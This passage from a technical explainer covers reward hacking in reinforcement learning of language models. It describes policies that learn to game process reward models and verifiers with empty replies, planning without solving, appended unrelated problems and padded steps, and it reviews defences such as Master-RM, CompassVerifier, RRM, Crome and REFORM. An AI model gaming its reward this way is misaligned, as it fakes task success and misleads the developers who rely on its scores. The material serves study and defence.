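- They replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing at all.

The replies in the last group arose because the reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a step depends only on the question and the text up to that point. When it scores "Thank you." as a first step, it can't use the fact that the response ends there. A high score would be understandable if a full solution followed, since a polite phrase contains no mathematical error, but the reward model gives the same score when no solution follows.

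This kind of hacking is probably avoidable with the current architecture, although Cheng and colleagues consider it inevitable. A reward model can learn from labeled examples that "Happy Birthday." is a bad step in a mathematical solution, even without seeing the end of the response. PRM800K presumably contains few such examples, since its steps come from attempts to solve problems. A developer could also add a separate score for the completed response, which would show that the answer is missing.

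Automatic step labels could make the problem worse. Math-Shepherd labels a step by having a language model continue from it several times and checking how often the continuations reach the right answer. A harmless opening phrase hardly changes that rate, so on an easy problem that the model solves 90% of the time from the beginning, "Thank you." would get a label of about 0.9. That label would accurately estimate the chance of success from that point, but it would be far too high as a reward for a response that ended there.

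### Adding up the step scores or taking the lowest

Planning without solving had a different cause, the way training combined the scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with its own score plus all later scores. Cheng and colleagues show the effect on a nine-step response to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps only planned the solution, and scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The six solution steps scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. The planning steps therefore get credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps get negative credits. Ignoring the baseline that training subtracts, the update makes planning more likely and solving less likely.

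PURE uses the lowest score in the response instead. Every step up to the worst one gets that lowest score as its credit, and the steps after it get 0. In this response the seventh step is the worst, so the first seven steps each get −0.70. The planning steps no longer benefit, because they led to a failed solution. In practice the method reweights the scores, so the rest of the training code can stay the same:

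$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)} \cdot r_i$$

Low scores get most of the weight, and a smaller $T$ brings the total closer to the minimum. With $T = 0.1$, the value used in training, the reweighted scores of this response add up to −0.66.

The next table compares the two rules on complete responses. The first row is the response just described, and the second is the same response if it had ended after the plan. The scores in the other three rows are invented.

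| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and flawed solution | As above | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| The plan alone | 0.97, 0.75, 0.99 | 2.71 | 0.75 |
| The plan and a correct solution | Plan as above, then six steps at 0.90 | 8.11 | 0.75 |
| Ten planning steps | 0.90 each | 9.00 | 0.90 |
| "Thank you." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If training adds up the step scores, a policy can always gain by writing another planning step, and ten planning steps score higher than a correct solution. Using the lowest step score instead removes that incentive, because an extra step can never raise it. But an extra step can lower it, so the policy has no reason to continue after one highly rated step. The response "Thank you.", which scores worst under the sum, therefore scores best under the minimum.

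The training runs largely matched this arithmetic. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematical benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps. Then, at step 270, the reward from the process reward model rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, because the policy had started to write irrelevant or empty responses. This happened in every experiment where the process reward model was the only source of reward.

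Before that point, the minimum worked well. The best checkpoint's five benchmark scores average 48.3 (the paper gives 49.3), the same as a policy trained on checked answers alone. On one benchmark, it matched that policy's accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. But a developer has to notice the collapse and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Checking final answers against references on about 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented the empty responses and kept training stable with the minimum rule. The average benchmark score also rose to 53.3, but that gain is less certain than the stability because nearly all of it came from one competition set of 40 problems, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. Training with the sum collapsed at step 25 with or without these checks.

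The mixture has limits too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in another run, the policy began to write long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed at step 365, only five updates after the first signs of collapse. Giving such responses a reward of 0 helped little, because the policy found forms of repetition that the detector missed. They say the process reward model missed the repetition because its training data contained no such patterns.

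### When the number of steps changes the reward

The extremely long single steps came from the baseline, the average reward that training subtracts. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward once for every step. Suppose the average is 0.2 and two responses each have a total reward of 1. A response with four steps is left with $1 - 4 \times 0.2 = 0.2$, while one with a single step is left with 0.8. The policy can therefore score higher by removing the breaks between steps without changing the solution. They avoided this by spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps.

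*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) found the same behavior with a different kind of process reward model, a generative one that reads the whole solution before it writes a verdict on each step. One of the paper's reward formulas divides each step's reward by the number of steps. Each step in a correct four-step solution gets 1/4, but a correct solution written as a single step gets 1, the highest possible step reward. The formula then subtracts an average for each step, as in the example above, and the policies learned to write single-step solutions. The reward model still tried to divide the long step into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough for a positive reward. These responses contained full solutions, so they weren't vacuous, but they defeated the purpose of scoring each step.

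A formula that rewards the share of correct steps has the opposite effect. Rahman and colleagues tried

$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \cdot y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is 1 if the reward model accepts the solution as a whole. The policies broke simple operations into many small steps. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with additions spelled out as several intermediate calculations. Each extra step is correct but adds almost nothing, so it works as filler inside a real solution. If a rejected solution has one wrong step and 38 trivial correct ones, it still earns 0.39.

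A reward model that read the whole response could also judge the wrong problem. When the reward depended only on the final verdict and the format was unrestricted, the policies attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated one that they could already solve. The reward model accepted these responses because of the appended solution, even though its input included the original question. The two versions that judged each step of a response were giving the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

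Simple format rules stopped this by requiring each response to contain exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. With these rules, a policy that learned from the final verdict of the version that explains its judgments averaged 47.4% on six mathematical benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one that learned from reference answers. A reward model without a reference answer can therefore provide good rewards in mathematics, at least when a program first rejects responses with no answer or more than one.

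## How does training on labelled invalid answers reduce the errors?

When simple rules can't filter out vacuous responses, the verifier has to learn to reject them. Zhao and colleagues trained verifiers to do this using vacuous responses labelled "not correct" (invalid negatives). They call the resulting verifiers Master-RMs.

### The Master-RM recipe

The recipe starts from a dataset of 160,000 verdicts that Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) built in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* to train a judge that needed less compute, not one that was more robust. Their policy reached 58.8% on school mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter judge that had not been fine-tuned for the task, compared with 62.7% with Qwen2.5-72B, so they trained the small model on the large one's verdicts. They took 20,000 questions from Chinese school mathematics and 20,000 from college exams in dozens of subjects. Qwen2.5-7B wrote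 four responses to each question during a reinforcement learning run, and Qwen2.5-72B labelled each response as matching the reference or not. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these labels produced Multi-sub RM, the specialised verifier that accepted the least filler in Zhao's static test.

Zhao and colleagues then added the invalid negatives:

1. They drew 20,000 questions at random from Su's data.
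2. GPT-4o-mini solved each question step by step, with a line break after every sentence.
3. They kept the first sentence of each solution and discarded the rest.
4. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, after checking that none of the ten test responses was among them.
5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples for one epoch, which is a single pass through the data. They repeated this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

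The training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log P_\theta(y \mid q, o, a^*),$$

where $y$ is the label, YES or NO, and the sum runs over the original examples and the added ones. If the verifier gives NO a probability of only 0.3 for one of the cut sentences, that example adds 1.20 to the loss. At a probability of 0.99 it adds 0.01. With batches of 128 examples, the whole pass takes about 1,400 updates, and an average batch contains 14 of the negatives.

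One of the questions is how much Mr. Wang pays to insure property for 120,000 yuan at an annual premium of 5%. The reference answer is 6,000 yuan. GPT-4o-mini's first sentence mentioned the premium and ended with "we start by identifying the insured amount". The verifier's training example consists of the question, the reference answer and this sentence, with the label NO.

The sentence is fluent, repeats the question's vocabulary and describes a sensible first step, but it contains no answer. A verifier that relied on grammar or topic would accept it. A string of random characters would be a less useful negative example, because the verifier could learn to reject gibberish without checking for an answer.

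The original data also includes four real responses to the same question. If one of them is correct, it and the invalid answer have the same question and reference but opposite labels, so the verifier can label both correctly only by using the response.

A weakness of the recipe is that the first sentence sometimes contains the answer. Zhao and colleagues say that first sentences typically have little or no substance, but they don't describe any step for removing the exceptions. Such exceptions are probably rare in mathematics, but in the college exams, where the answer may be a single term, a model could easily give it in its first sentence. Labelling that sentence NO would teach the verifier to reject a correct answer.

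### Where the improvement comes from

This table gives the false positive rates on Zhao's ten vacuous responses, calculated as before.

| Verifier | Training as a verifier | Average (%) | Worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Multi-sub RM | 160,000 ordinary verdicts | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-7B | The same verdicts and 20,000 negatives | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Master-RM-32B | As for Master-RM-7B, with a larger base model | 0.8 | 5.4 |

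The error rate fell by 12.5 points between the first and third rows. Training on ordinary verdicts accounts for the first 11.5 points, and adding the negatives accounts for the last one. Each step, though, removed roughly nine-tenths of the errors that remained.

The second step may matter more in training than one percentage point suggests. On questions that a policy never solves, it can gain from filler if the verifier accepts filler more often than wrong attempts. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong attempts, a policy could gain from filler that passes 11.5% of the time but not from filler that passes 2.9%.

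The size of the first step is uncertain because the comparison also changes the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B received Zhao's general prompt, while Multi-sub RM received the prompt Su's group had trained it with, which describes the response as the final step of an incomplete solution. Changing the prompt alone can have an effect this large. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the general prompt, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B accepted an average of 1.9% of the filler, almost as little as Multi-sub RM. They don't report testing the untrained model with Su's prompt, which would have separated the effect of training from the effect of the prompt.

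The comparison between Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B is better controlled because both use the same base model, prompt and ordinary data. But each was trained only once, so some of the difference between them could be due to chance. The 32-billion-parameter model has no version trained without the negatives to compare it with.

### How a vulnerable judge could supply good labels

Multi-sub RM rejects nearly all filler, although its labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts most of it. Qwen2.5-72B probably had little filler to label, and later training runs support this. Su and colleagues trained policies on other questions from the same two collections, with the same algorithm and judge. The judge marked 61.6% of these policies' answers to the mathematics questions correct, and 28.4% of their answers to the college questions. In Zhao's collapsed run, the same judge accepted about 90% of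 the responses, and in the static test it accepted 51.4% of filler on the same college questions that Su's group used for testing. If Su's policies had switched to filler, their scores would almost certainly have been higher. The run that produced the labels was very similar, so its responses were probably real attempts as well.

The ordinary labels also penalise a judge that assesses the reference instead of the response, since it would return YES to nearly everything. Before training, the judge accepted 43.4% of the policy's mathematics answers and 15.0% of its college answers. After training, it accepted 61.6% and 28.4%. Half of the questions came from each collection, so somewhere between 29% and 45% of the labels should be YES. A small model that approved the reference every time would get more than half of the examples wrong. Fine-tuning therefore pushes it to compare the response with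 the reference, and a response consisting only of a colon contains nothing that matches.

The large judge may also have been stricter under Su's prompt, which contains only the last line of the response, than under the prompt Zhao's group used to measure its errors. At the error rates that group found, a policy could have earned 0.705 on the college questions by writing only "Let's solve this problem step by step.", far more than it earned by answering. The policies in Su's runs apparently didn't drift towards such openers. This is weak evidence that the judge was stricter, because the policies may never have ended a response after an opener.

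Training on ordinary verdicts doesn't always reduce these errors. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier on such verdicts, though with written reasoning included, and a policy still exploited it.

### The cost to ordinary judging

Adding 20,000 examples labelled NO could make a verifier reject more correct answers. Zhao and colleagues looked for such a cost on the two public test sets and on their own collection of ordinary responses:

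| Test | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM-7B | Master-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench, accuracy (%) | 95.00 | 94.45 | 95.15 |
| VerifyBench-Hard, accuracy (%) | 82.50 | 84.40 | 86.80 |
| VerifyBench-Hard, macro F1 (%) | 78.42 | 80.98 | 81.96 |
| Agreement with people on 500 responses (Cohen's kappa) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Agreement with GPT-4o on 2,500 responses (Cohen's kappa) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

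The changes at 7 billion parameters are small. The published accuracies are multiples of 0.05 points on VerifyBench and 0.1 on the hard version, which implies about 2,000 and 1,000 items. Master-RM-7B therefore got about 11 more items wrong on VerifyBench and 19 fewer wrong on the hard version, and neither difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. Agreement with people fell by two or three responses out of 500.

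Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for how well the verifier identifies correct answers and one for how well it identifies incorrect answers. It rose along with accuracy on the hard set, so it is unlikely that the verifier just outputs NO more often at the expense of correct answers. The false negative rate would measure more directly how often the verifier rejects correct answers, but Zhao and colleagues don't report it.

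### What the experiments leave untested

The researchers report only one mixture, with 20,000 negatives of a single kind. They don't show what happens with 200 or 2,000 negatives, with blank answers instead of sentences, or with 20,000 additional ordinary mistakes. The last would be an important control because it would show whether the verifier needs vacuous examples or just more examples labelled NO.

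A much smaller number of cut sentences might be enough. When YES and NO are the only possible outputs, an example pushes the verifier towards its label with a strength proportional to $1 - P_\theta(y)$, where $P_\theta(y)$ is the probability the verifier already gives that label. A cut sentence that the verifier accepts with probability 0.7 therefore pushes it 70 times as hard as one it already rejects with probability 0.99. The cut sentences are very similar, so the later ones in the pass probably changed the verifier very little.

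Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy using rewards from a Master-RM. Their test shows that the verifier rejects ten fixed responses, but a policy in training could find other invalid responses that it accepts.

Such a run could show a benefit from the negatives only if it succeeded where Multi-sub RM fails, and Multi-sub RM already works well in several settings. Su and colleagues used it to train policies on up to 100,000 questions. The mathematics score reached 65.0% and the college score 35.0%, while policies rewarded by simple rules fell to 51.7% and 16.9%. Qwen2.5-72B graded these tests, so the scores alone don't rule out that some filler was marked correct. But Liu and colleagues trained a small policy with Multi-sub RM and graded it with Math-Verify, which hardly ever accepts filler. Its score on 500 problems from MATH rose from 34.1% to 80.5%. A more informative experiment would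 use questions that the policy can rarely solve, from the kind of data on which Multi-sub RM accepts the most filler.

### CompassVerifier and the label "Invalid"

The prompt for CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues' three-label verifier, defines Invalid responses as those that are truncated, very repetitive, irrelevant to the question or refusals. In one example, the task is to calculate a heat transfer coefficient for a falling droplet of molten lead. The response sets up a formula, starts on the droplet's volume and breaks off mid-word. It is labelled Invalid, whereas Zhao's scheme would label it NO.

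The training and test data both come from 1.3 million responses by 53 language models. Three Qwen2.5 judges assessed each response, and the researchers discarded those on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several prompts, and the responses on which its verdicts agreed went into the training data. People labelled about 5,000 of the remaining responses, which the researchers filtered further to produce the test set, VerifierBench. Most of the disputed responses were incorrect, which suggests that language models tend to be too lenient as judges.

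This procedure is good at finding responses that judges disagree on, but it misses errors that all of them make. If all three Qwen2.5 judges accept the same reasoning opener, the procedure drops the response from the data as an easy case. A script also removed duplicate responses, most of which were invalid. VerifierBench therefore probably contains little of the filler that every judge wrongly accepts, even though it has a label for such responses.

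The largest part of the training set is 54,420 examples from this procedure. Another 18,118 show the same formula in different notations. The last 24,294 come from what Liu and colleagues call error-driven adversarial augmentation, in which each example targets a known kind of error and has the right label. Experts first checked 5,000 labelled responses and wrote down why a judge had gone wrong. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group these reasons into more than 20 categories. Finally, DeepSeek-V3 turned the categories into 34 templates, which specify a type of question and a type of error, and generated new examples from them.

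They measured the effect on the 7-billion-parameter version, counting Invalid as Incorrect:

| Training data | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base set only | 84.0 | 79.8 |
| With error-driven examples | 86.4 | 82.0 |
| With formula examples | 86.7 | 82.8 |
| With both | 87.5 | 83.4 |

The error-driven examples raised accuracy by 2.4 points on their own, but by only 0.8 when added to the formula examples. Both figures are weak evidence about filler, because many of the generated examples target the opposite error, in which a judge rejects an answer that people would accept despite a minor flaw, and because the scoring gives no credit for telling an invalid response from a wrong one. Still, the result shows that a developer can find a verifier's errors, generate more examples of them and reduce them by training. Training on invalid negatives relies on the same principle.

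A second test scored all three labels. These are averages over four subject areas, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy, two labels | Accuracy, three labels | Macro F1, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8 | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5 | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0 | 83.7 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1 | 74.4 | 60.9 |
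| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 67.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.6 | 62.2 | 50.7 |

Adding the third label, Invalid, lowers CompassVerifier's accuracy by less than two points and that of the general-purpose models by between four and nine. Liu and colleagues found that general-purpose models often overlook truncation and repetition. GPT-4o lost 8.7 points although only 7% of the items are Invalid, so it probably also labelled some ordinary wrong answers Invalid. CompassVerifier has an advantage because its training data came from the same procedure as the test.

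### Is a separate label better than NO?

Liu and colleagues argue that invalid responses need their own label because they are especially prone to reward hacking. In their reinforcement learning runs, however, the reward was 1 for a correct response and 0 for an error. If Invalid and Incorrect both receive 0, the policy gets the same reward as it would from a verifier with two labels. Any benefit must then come from what the verifier learns, and no experiment has compared a verifier trained with three labels to one trained on the same examples with two.

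The label could affect the policy if Invalid earned less than Incorrect. Suppose the verifier accepts a piece of filler on a share $f$ of questions, labels it Invalid on a share $d$, and an Invalid response costs the policy a penalty $c$. The filler then earns

$$f - c\,d.$$

With $f = 0.1$, $d = 0.8$ and $c = 0.5$, this comes to −0.3. An honest attempt earns at least 0 unless the verifier mistakes it for an invalid response, so filler would be the worse choice even on questions the policy never solves. Without the penalty, the same filler earns 0.1, which can be more than an honest attempt earns on a hard question.

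The penalty would also apply when a policy runs out of space halfway through a good solution, which might teach it to guess quickly on problems that need long reasoning. Confusing Incorrect with Invalid does no harm when both receive a reward of 0, but it would distort the reward if they received different amounts. This would happen regularly because the boundary between the two labels is often unclear.

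A plain NO is therefore enough for a verifier that only supplies a reward of 0 or 1, and such labels are easier to collect. The third label, Invalid, is more useful for monitoring, because a rising share of Invalid responses during training can reveal a length limit that is too tight or a policy that has started to refuse. Liu and colleagues also include defective questions in this category, but for monitoring it would be better to leave them out. A defect is a reason to remove the question from the training set and gives the developer no information about the response.

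### The risk of teaching "short means wrong"

Poorly chosen negative examples can teach a verifier the wrong rule, as developers of dialogue systems found earlier. They trained models to judge whether a reply suits a conversation, usually with real replies as good examples and replies from random other conversations as bad ones. A random reply seldom shares words with the conversation, so the models learned to treat any reply on the same topic as good. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, generated bad replies that stayed on topic. In one method, they blanked out parts of a relevant reply and had a language model fill the gaps to suit a different conversation. Training with these replies raised one model's accuracy on misleading replies written by people from 77.8% to 87.5%, while its accuracy on random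 replies fell from 89.3% to 88.3%. A second method, which built new replies around words related to the conversation, raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.30 to 0.38. The researchers also tried to avoid generating acceptable replies by accident, since these would be wrongly labelled as bad.

Zhao's cut sentences are on topic too, so they don't teach a verifier that relevance is enough. But each is a single sentence labelled NO, so a verifier could learn to reject anything short. That would be a serious fault, because "6,000" is a good answer to the insurance question.

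How strongly the model learns this false lesson depends on the rest of the data. Suppose a developer has 160,000 full solutions, of which 8,000 are short, and half of the short ones are correct and labelled YES. After the developer adds 20,000 cut sentences labelled NO, only 4,000 of the 28,000 short responses, or 14%, are labelled YES, and short length alone becomes a good predictor of NO.

Su's data avoids most of this problem, apparently by accident. The verifier's prompt contains only the last line of each response, so the correct answers in the training set are mostly short too. If nearly all the examples are short, adding the negatives reduces the share labelled YES by only one-ninth, for example from 37% to 33%. A developer who used the same method with full solutions would lose this protection.

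All four cut sentences that Zhao and colleagues print begin with "To find" or "To solve". The negatives also come from GPT-4o-mini, while the ordinary responses come from Qwen2.5-7B. A verifier might therefore still learn to reject superficial cues, such as these opening words or GPT-4o-mini's style, and mark down correct answers that share them.

The remedy is to include examples in which the cue and the label don't go together. For the insurance question, a balanced set could look like this (apart from the cut sentence, the responses are invented):

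| Response | Length | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "6,000" | Very short | YES |
| "To find the premium, take 5% of 120,000, which gives 6,000 yuan." | One sentence | YES |
| GPT-4o-mini's first sentence | One sentence | NO |
| "600 yuan" | Very short | NO |
| Three paragraphs on how insurance premiums work | Long | NO |
| A full solution without its last line | Long | NO |

No single feature such as length, style or topic predicts the label in this set. GPT-4o-mini has already written many of the positive examples, so they would take almost no extra work. The last sentence of a solution usually states the answer, so a developer could keep that sentence whenever the answer is correct and label it YES. This positive example would come from the same model as the negative one and have a similar length. Liu and colleagues also removed different portions of the reasoning from long responses in their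 training data, to make their verifier more robust to long inputs. When the final answer is left in place, such examples also train the verifier not to base its verdict on the amount of reasoning.

Master-RM-7B's steady accuracy on VerifyBench suggests that it didn't learn to reject all short answers. A more direct test is to submit the reference answer itself as the response. Every NO is then an error, so the test needs no human labels. This measures false negatives on short answers, just as submitting a blank or a colon measures false positives.

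## How are invalid negatives built for preference, rubric and robot rewards?

When training a verifier, developers can label a cut-off solution NO with little risk, because the reference answer shows what is missing. Preference pairs have no reference answer, so developers who add a negative have to make sure it is worse than the other response in the pair. If it is actually better, the reward model learns to favour the worse response.

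### Answers taken from other prompts

A good answer to one question is usually a useless answer to another, and it costs nothing to produce. *RRM* describes a method that starts with one preference pair and draws two more pairs at random from the same dataset. This gives six responses, two written for the original prompt and four written for other prompts. Under the original prompt they form 15 possible pairs, 14 of them new:

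| Responses in the pair | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both written for this prompt | 1 (the original) | The annotators' choice wins |
| One written for this prompt, one for another | 8 | The one written for this prompt wins |
| Both written for other prompts | 6 | Tie |

Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. The preferred response recommends blotting and cold water, and the rejected one recommends hot water, which can set the stain. A summary of photosynthesis and a birthday poem come from the other two prompts. Both carpet answers rank above the summary and the poem, which tie with each other.

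In four of the eight pairs with a winner, the rejected response is preferred to an off-topic one. These pairs matter most for reward hacking, because when a policy often fails, its flawed attempts must still score higher than filler. In the toy reward model with three features, the flawed attempt scores higher than fluent off-topic text only if the on-topic feature has a weight above 3. The new pairs therefore favour a weight of 4 over a weight of 1, which the original pairs could not distinguish. They do not penalise an opener that restates the question, since it is both fluent and on topic.

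The tie label penalises any preference between two responses that both fail to answer the prompt, because such a preference can come only from features such as length or formatting.

The *RRM* experiment started with about 700,000 pairs and used a reward model built from Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open model from Google. This reward model reads both responses together and gives the probability that the first is better. Many of the 9.8 million new pairs were too easy to be useful, so the researchers ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its probability was at least 0.2 away from the right value, which is 0.5 for a tie. Together with the original data, this made 2.4 million pairs. About a third of the new pairs they checked met this threshold, although many of these were probably ties, where any confident preference is an error.

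The table gives accuracy on the parts of RewardBench, in per cent:

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| With pairs from other prompts | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

Scores fell in Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, so this method may not work well against filler in mathematical training. The researchers suggest that superficial features influence such tasks less, and that developers could use checkable answers for them instead.

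Policies also improved when the researchers trained them with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of responses ranked by the reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the average response shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Without the ties, the win rate was still 51.7%, and the score on another test, MT-Bench, was slightly higher. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the pairs in which an off-topic answer loses.

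In another experiment, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:", a phrase much like a reasoning opener, to the start of 10% of the preferred responses in the training data, so that the reward model could learn to favor it. They then added the phrase to some of the candidate responses to new prompts and used reward models to select the best of 8 or 64. The model trained with the additional pairs selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. But a complete response always followed the phrase, so the experiment doesn't show how either model would score the phrase alone.

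The labels are mostly correct, but they can be wrong when the borrowed response is a refusal or another stock reply that suits many prompts. For example, if a dangerous request has a harmful answer and the method borrows a refusal from another dangerous request, it ranks the harmful answer above the refusal. *RRM* assumes that even a rejected response is acceptable for its own prompt, which is doubtful for the safety datasets in its mixture. A developer could avoid these errors by leaving out such datasets or never borrowing refusals.

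### Answers changed in one respect

Off-topic answers teach a reward model little about the difference between a good answer and a slightly worse one. Srivastava and colleagues created closer comparisons with a method called Crome:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that determine quality for a question, such as factuality and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to change one attribute and as little else as possible. If it makes a good answer worse, the original wins the new pair. If it makes a weak answer better, the rewritten version wins.
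3. The researchers attach pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and label them as ties.
4. They discard the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles well.

For the carpet question, a rewrite might replace cold water with hot water and leave the rest of a good answer unchanged. The reward model can't tell which version is better from length or tone, so it has to use the advice itself.

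Pairs with a winner use the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. It has its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal and rises to 1.55 when they differ by 3 points, whichever response has the higher score.

The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared three kinds of training data. They tested the models on held-out pairs from that dataset, on RewardBench, and on reWordBench, which makes changes that shouldn't affect a ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. The creators of reWordBench had not released it, so Srivastava's group rebuilt it from the description. These are the accuracies in per cent for models that read both responses together, built from Gemma-2-9B-IT:

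| Training data | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| With pairs from other prompts (RRM) | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| With Crome's pairs | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

The improvement does not appear on the held-out pairs, where Crome does slightly worse than ordinary training. Most of its advantage over RRM on RewardBench came from safety (87.1% against 74.7%) and reasoning (94.4% against 87.3%). The averages hardly varied over three training runs, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. For reward models that score one response at a time, Crome's lead on RewardBench was only 2 points, and RRM did better on the Chat Hard part.

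When the Crome and RRM reward models each selected the best of 32 responses to the same prompts, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45.5% of the time and RRM's 22.0%, and the rest were ties.

Ties mattered much more here than in the *RRM* experiment. A version of Crome without any ties did worse than every version with them. The researchers also tried making ties by paraphrasing an answer and by rewriting the weaker answer so that its content matched the better one. Unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench, and matched content gave the best result on reWordBench. Using an unrelated question doesn't require rewriting the answers, so their content can't change by accident.

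Crome may need ties because its rewrites introduce cues of their own. If Gemini makes an answer clearer, the answer may also become longer, and the reward model could learn to prefer length. When the same two answers appear under an unrelated question, they still differ in length but are labeled a tie. In *RRM*, responses of every style both win and lose, so the pairs with a winner already discourage such shortcuts.

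The quality of the rewrites also matters. When the researchers replaced Gemini with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. The method still works with a weaker model, as they emphasise, but it lost half or more of its lead. They also acknowledge that a rewrite may change more than the intended attribute, and that making several model calls for every original pair could be expensive at scale.

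Crome's negatives are usually weaker answers, such as a carpet answer with one bad instruction, rather than vacuous ones. Its tied pairs include off-topic text, but they only train the reward model to score off-topic answers the same as each other. A model could give every off-topic answer 10 points and honest attempts 3, and still minimize every tie loss. Only the pairs in which Gemini has reduced an answer's relevance would push the off-topic answers' scores down.

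### Negatives that the reward model helps to find

Both methods so far add negatives without first looking for responses that a particular reward model overrates. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for such responses with a method called REFORM. They first need a policy that writes bad responses, and can get one by training on preference data with the labels reversed. At each position, this policy proposes its $k$ most probable next tokens, and the search picks the token that maximises

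$$r(x, y_{\le i}) + \alpha \log \pi^{-}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the text so far, $\pi^{-}$ is the bad policy, and $\alpha$ controls how much fluency counts. The result should be a bad response with a high score. A similar search with a good policy looks for good responses with low scores.

The researchers searched only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these influence the reward model most. They added a bad variant to the training data only if it scored higher than the preferred response, and a good variant only if it scored lower than the rejected one. Their two safety datasets had 42,537 and 75,077 pairs, so the search covered about 2,130 and 3,750 of them. If the search produces one variant of each kind per pair, the method enlarges each dataset by at most 10%.

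They then trained a new reward model from scratch on the combined data. To test it, they altered responses by adding unnecessary length, capital letters or repetition, or by misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less for the REFORM models than for models with ordinary or RRM training. Accuracy on unaltered pairs stayed about the same, as did the quality of policies trained with the new reward model.

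REFORM's main advantage was finding good responses with low scores, which random changes and prompts based on known attributes mostly failed to find. Both REFORM and these simpler methods found bad responses with high scores, the kind relevant to filler. A developer who only wants negatives may not need the more complicated search.

Its labels are also the least certain. The search favors responses with high scores, and when the reward model is right, those responses are good. The bad policy can therefore write an acceptable response that enters the data as a negative, and the filter can't detect this because it uses only the scores. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether the variants still belonged to the intended class, but only for the evaluation. For training, the researchers used the automatic variants directly because human labels would have cost too much. They recommend human checks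 where a developer can afford them.

REFORM could find vacuous responses only if the policy generated them, and a policy trained to be harmful will mostly generate harmful text. A developer could instead use a model that writes evasive or empty replies and leave the rest of the search unchanged. Searches found no published test of this variation. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also adds adversarial responses to the training data and reports that the resulting reward models are harder to exploit. It reports that RRM's simpler use of random responses is effective too.

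*HARVE* (2026) uses negatives without any further training. A reward model that outputs one number usually ends by multiplying its internal representation of the response, $h$, by a learned vector $w$, so the score is $w \cdot h$. The method compares good responses with matched responses that exploit the reward model, and estimates the directions in which their representations differ. It then removes the part of $w$ that lies along those directions:

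$$w' = w - P_S w,$$

where $P_S$ is the projection onto the space that these directions span. Differences along them no longer affect the score. On a benchmark of 1,203 such pairs, across eight reward models, this worked better than fine-tuning while preserving general performance. It needs only a small set of examples, but someone still has to make sure that the response labelled as bad really is bad.

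### Responses that avoid the answer

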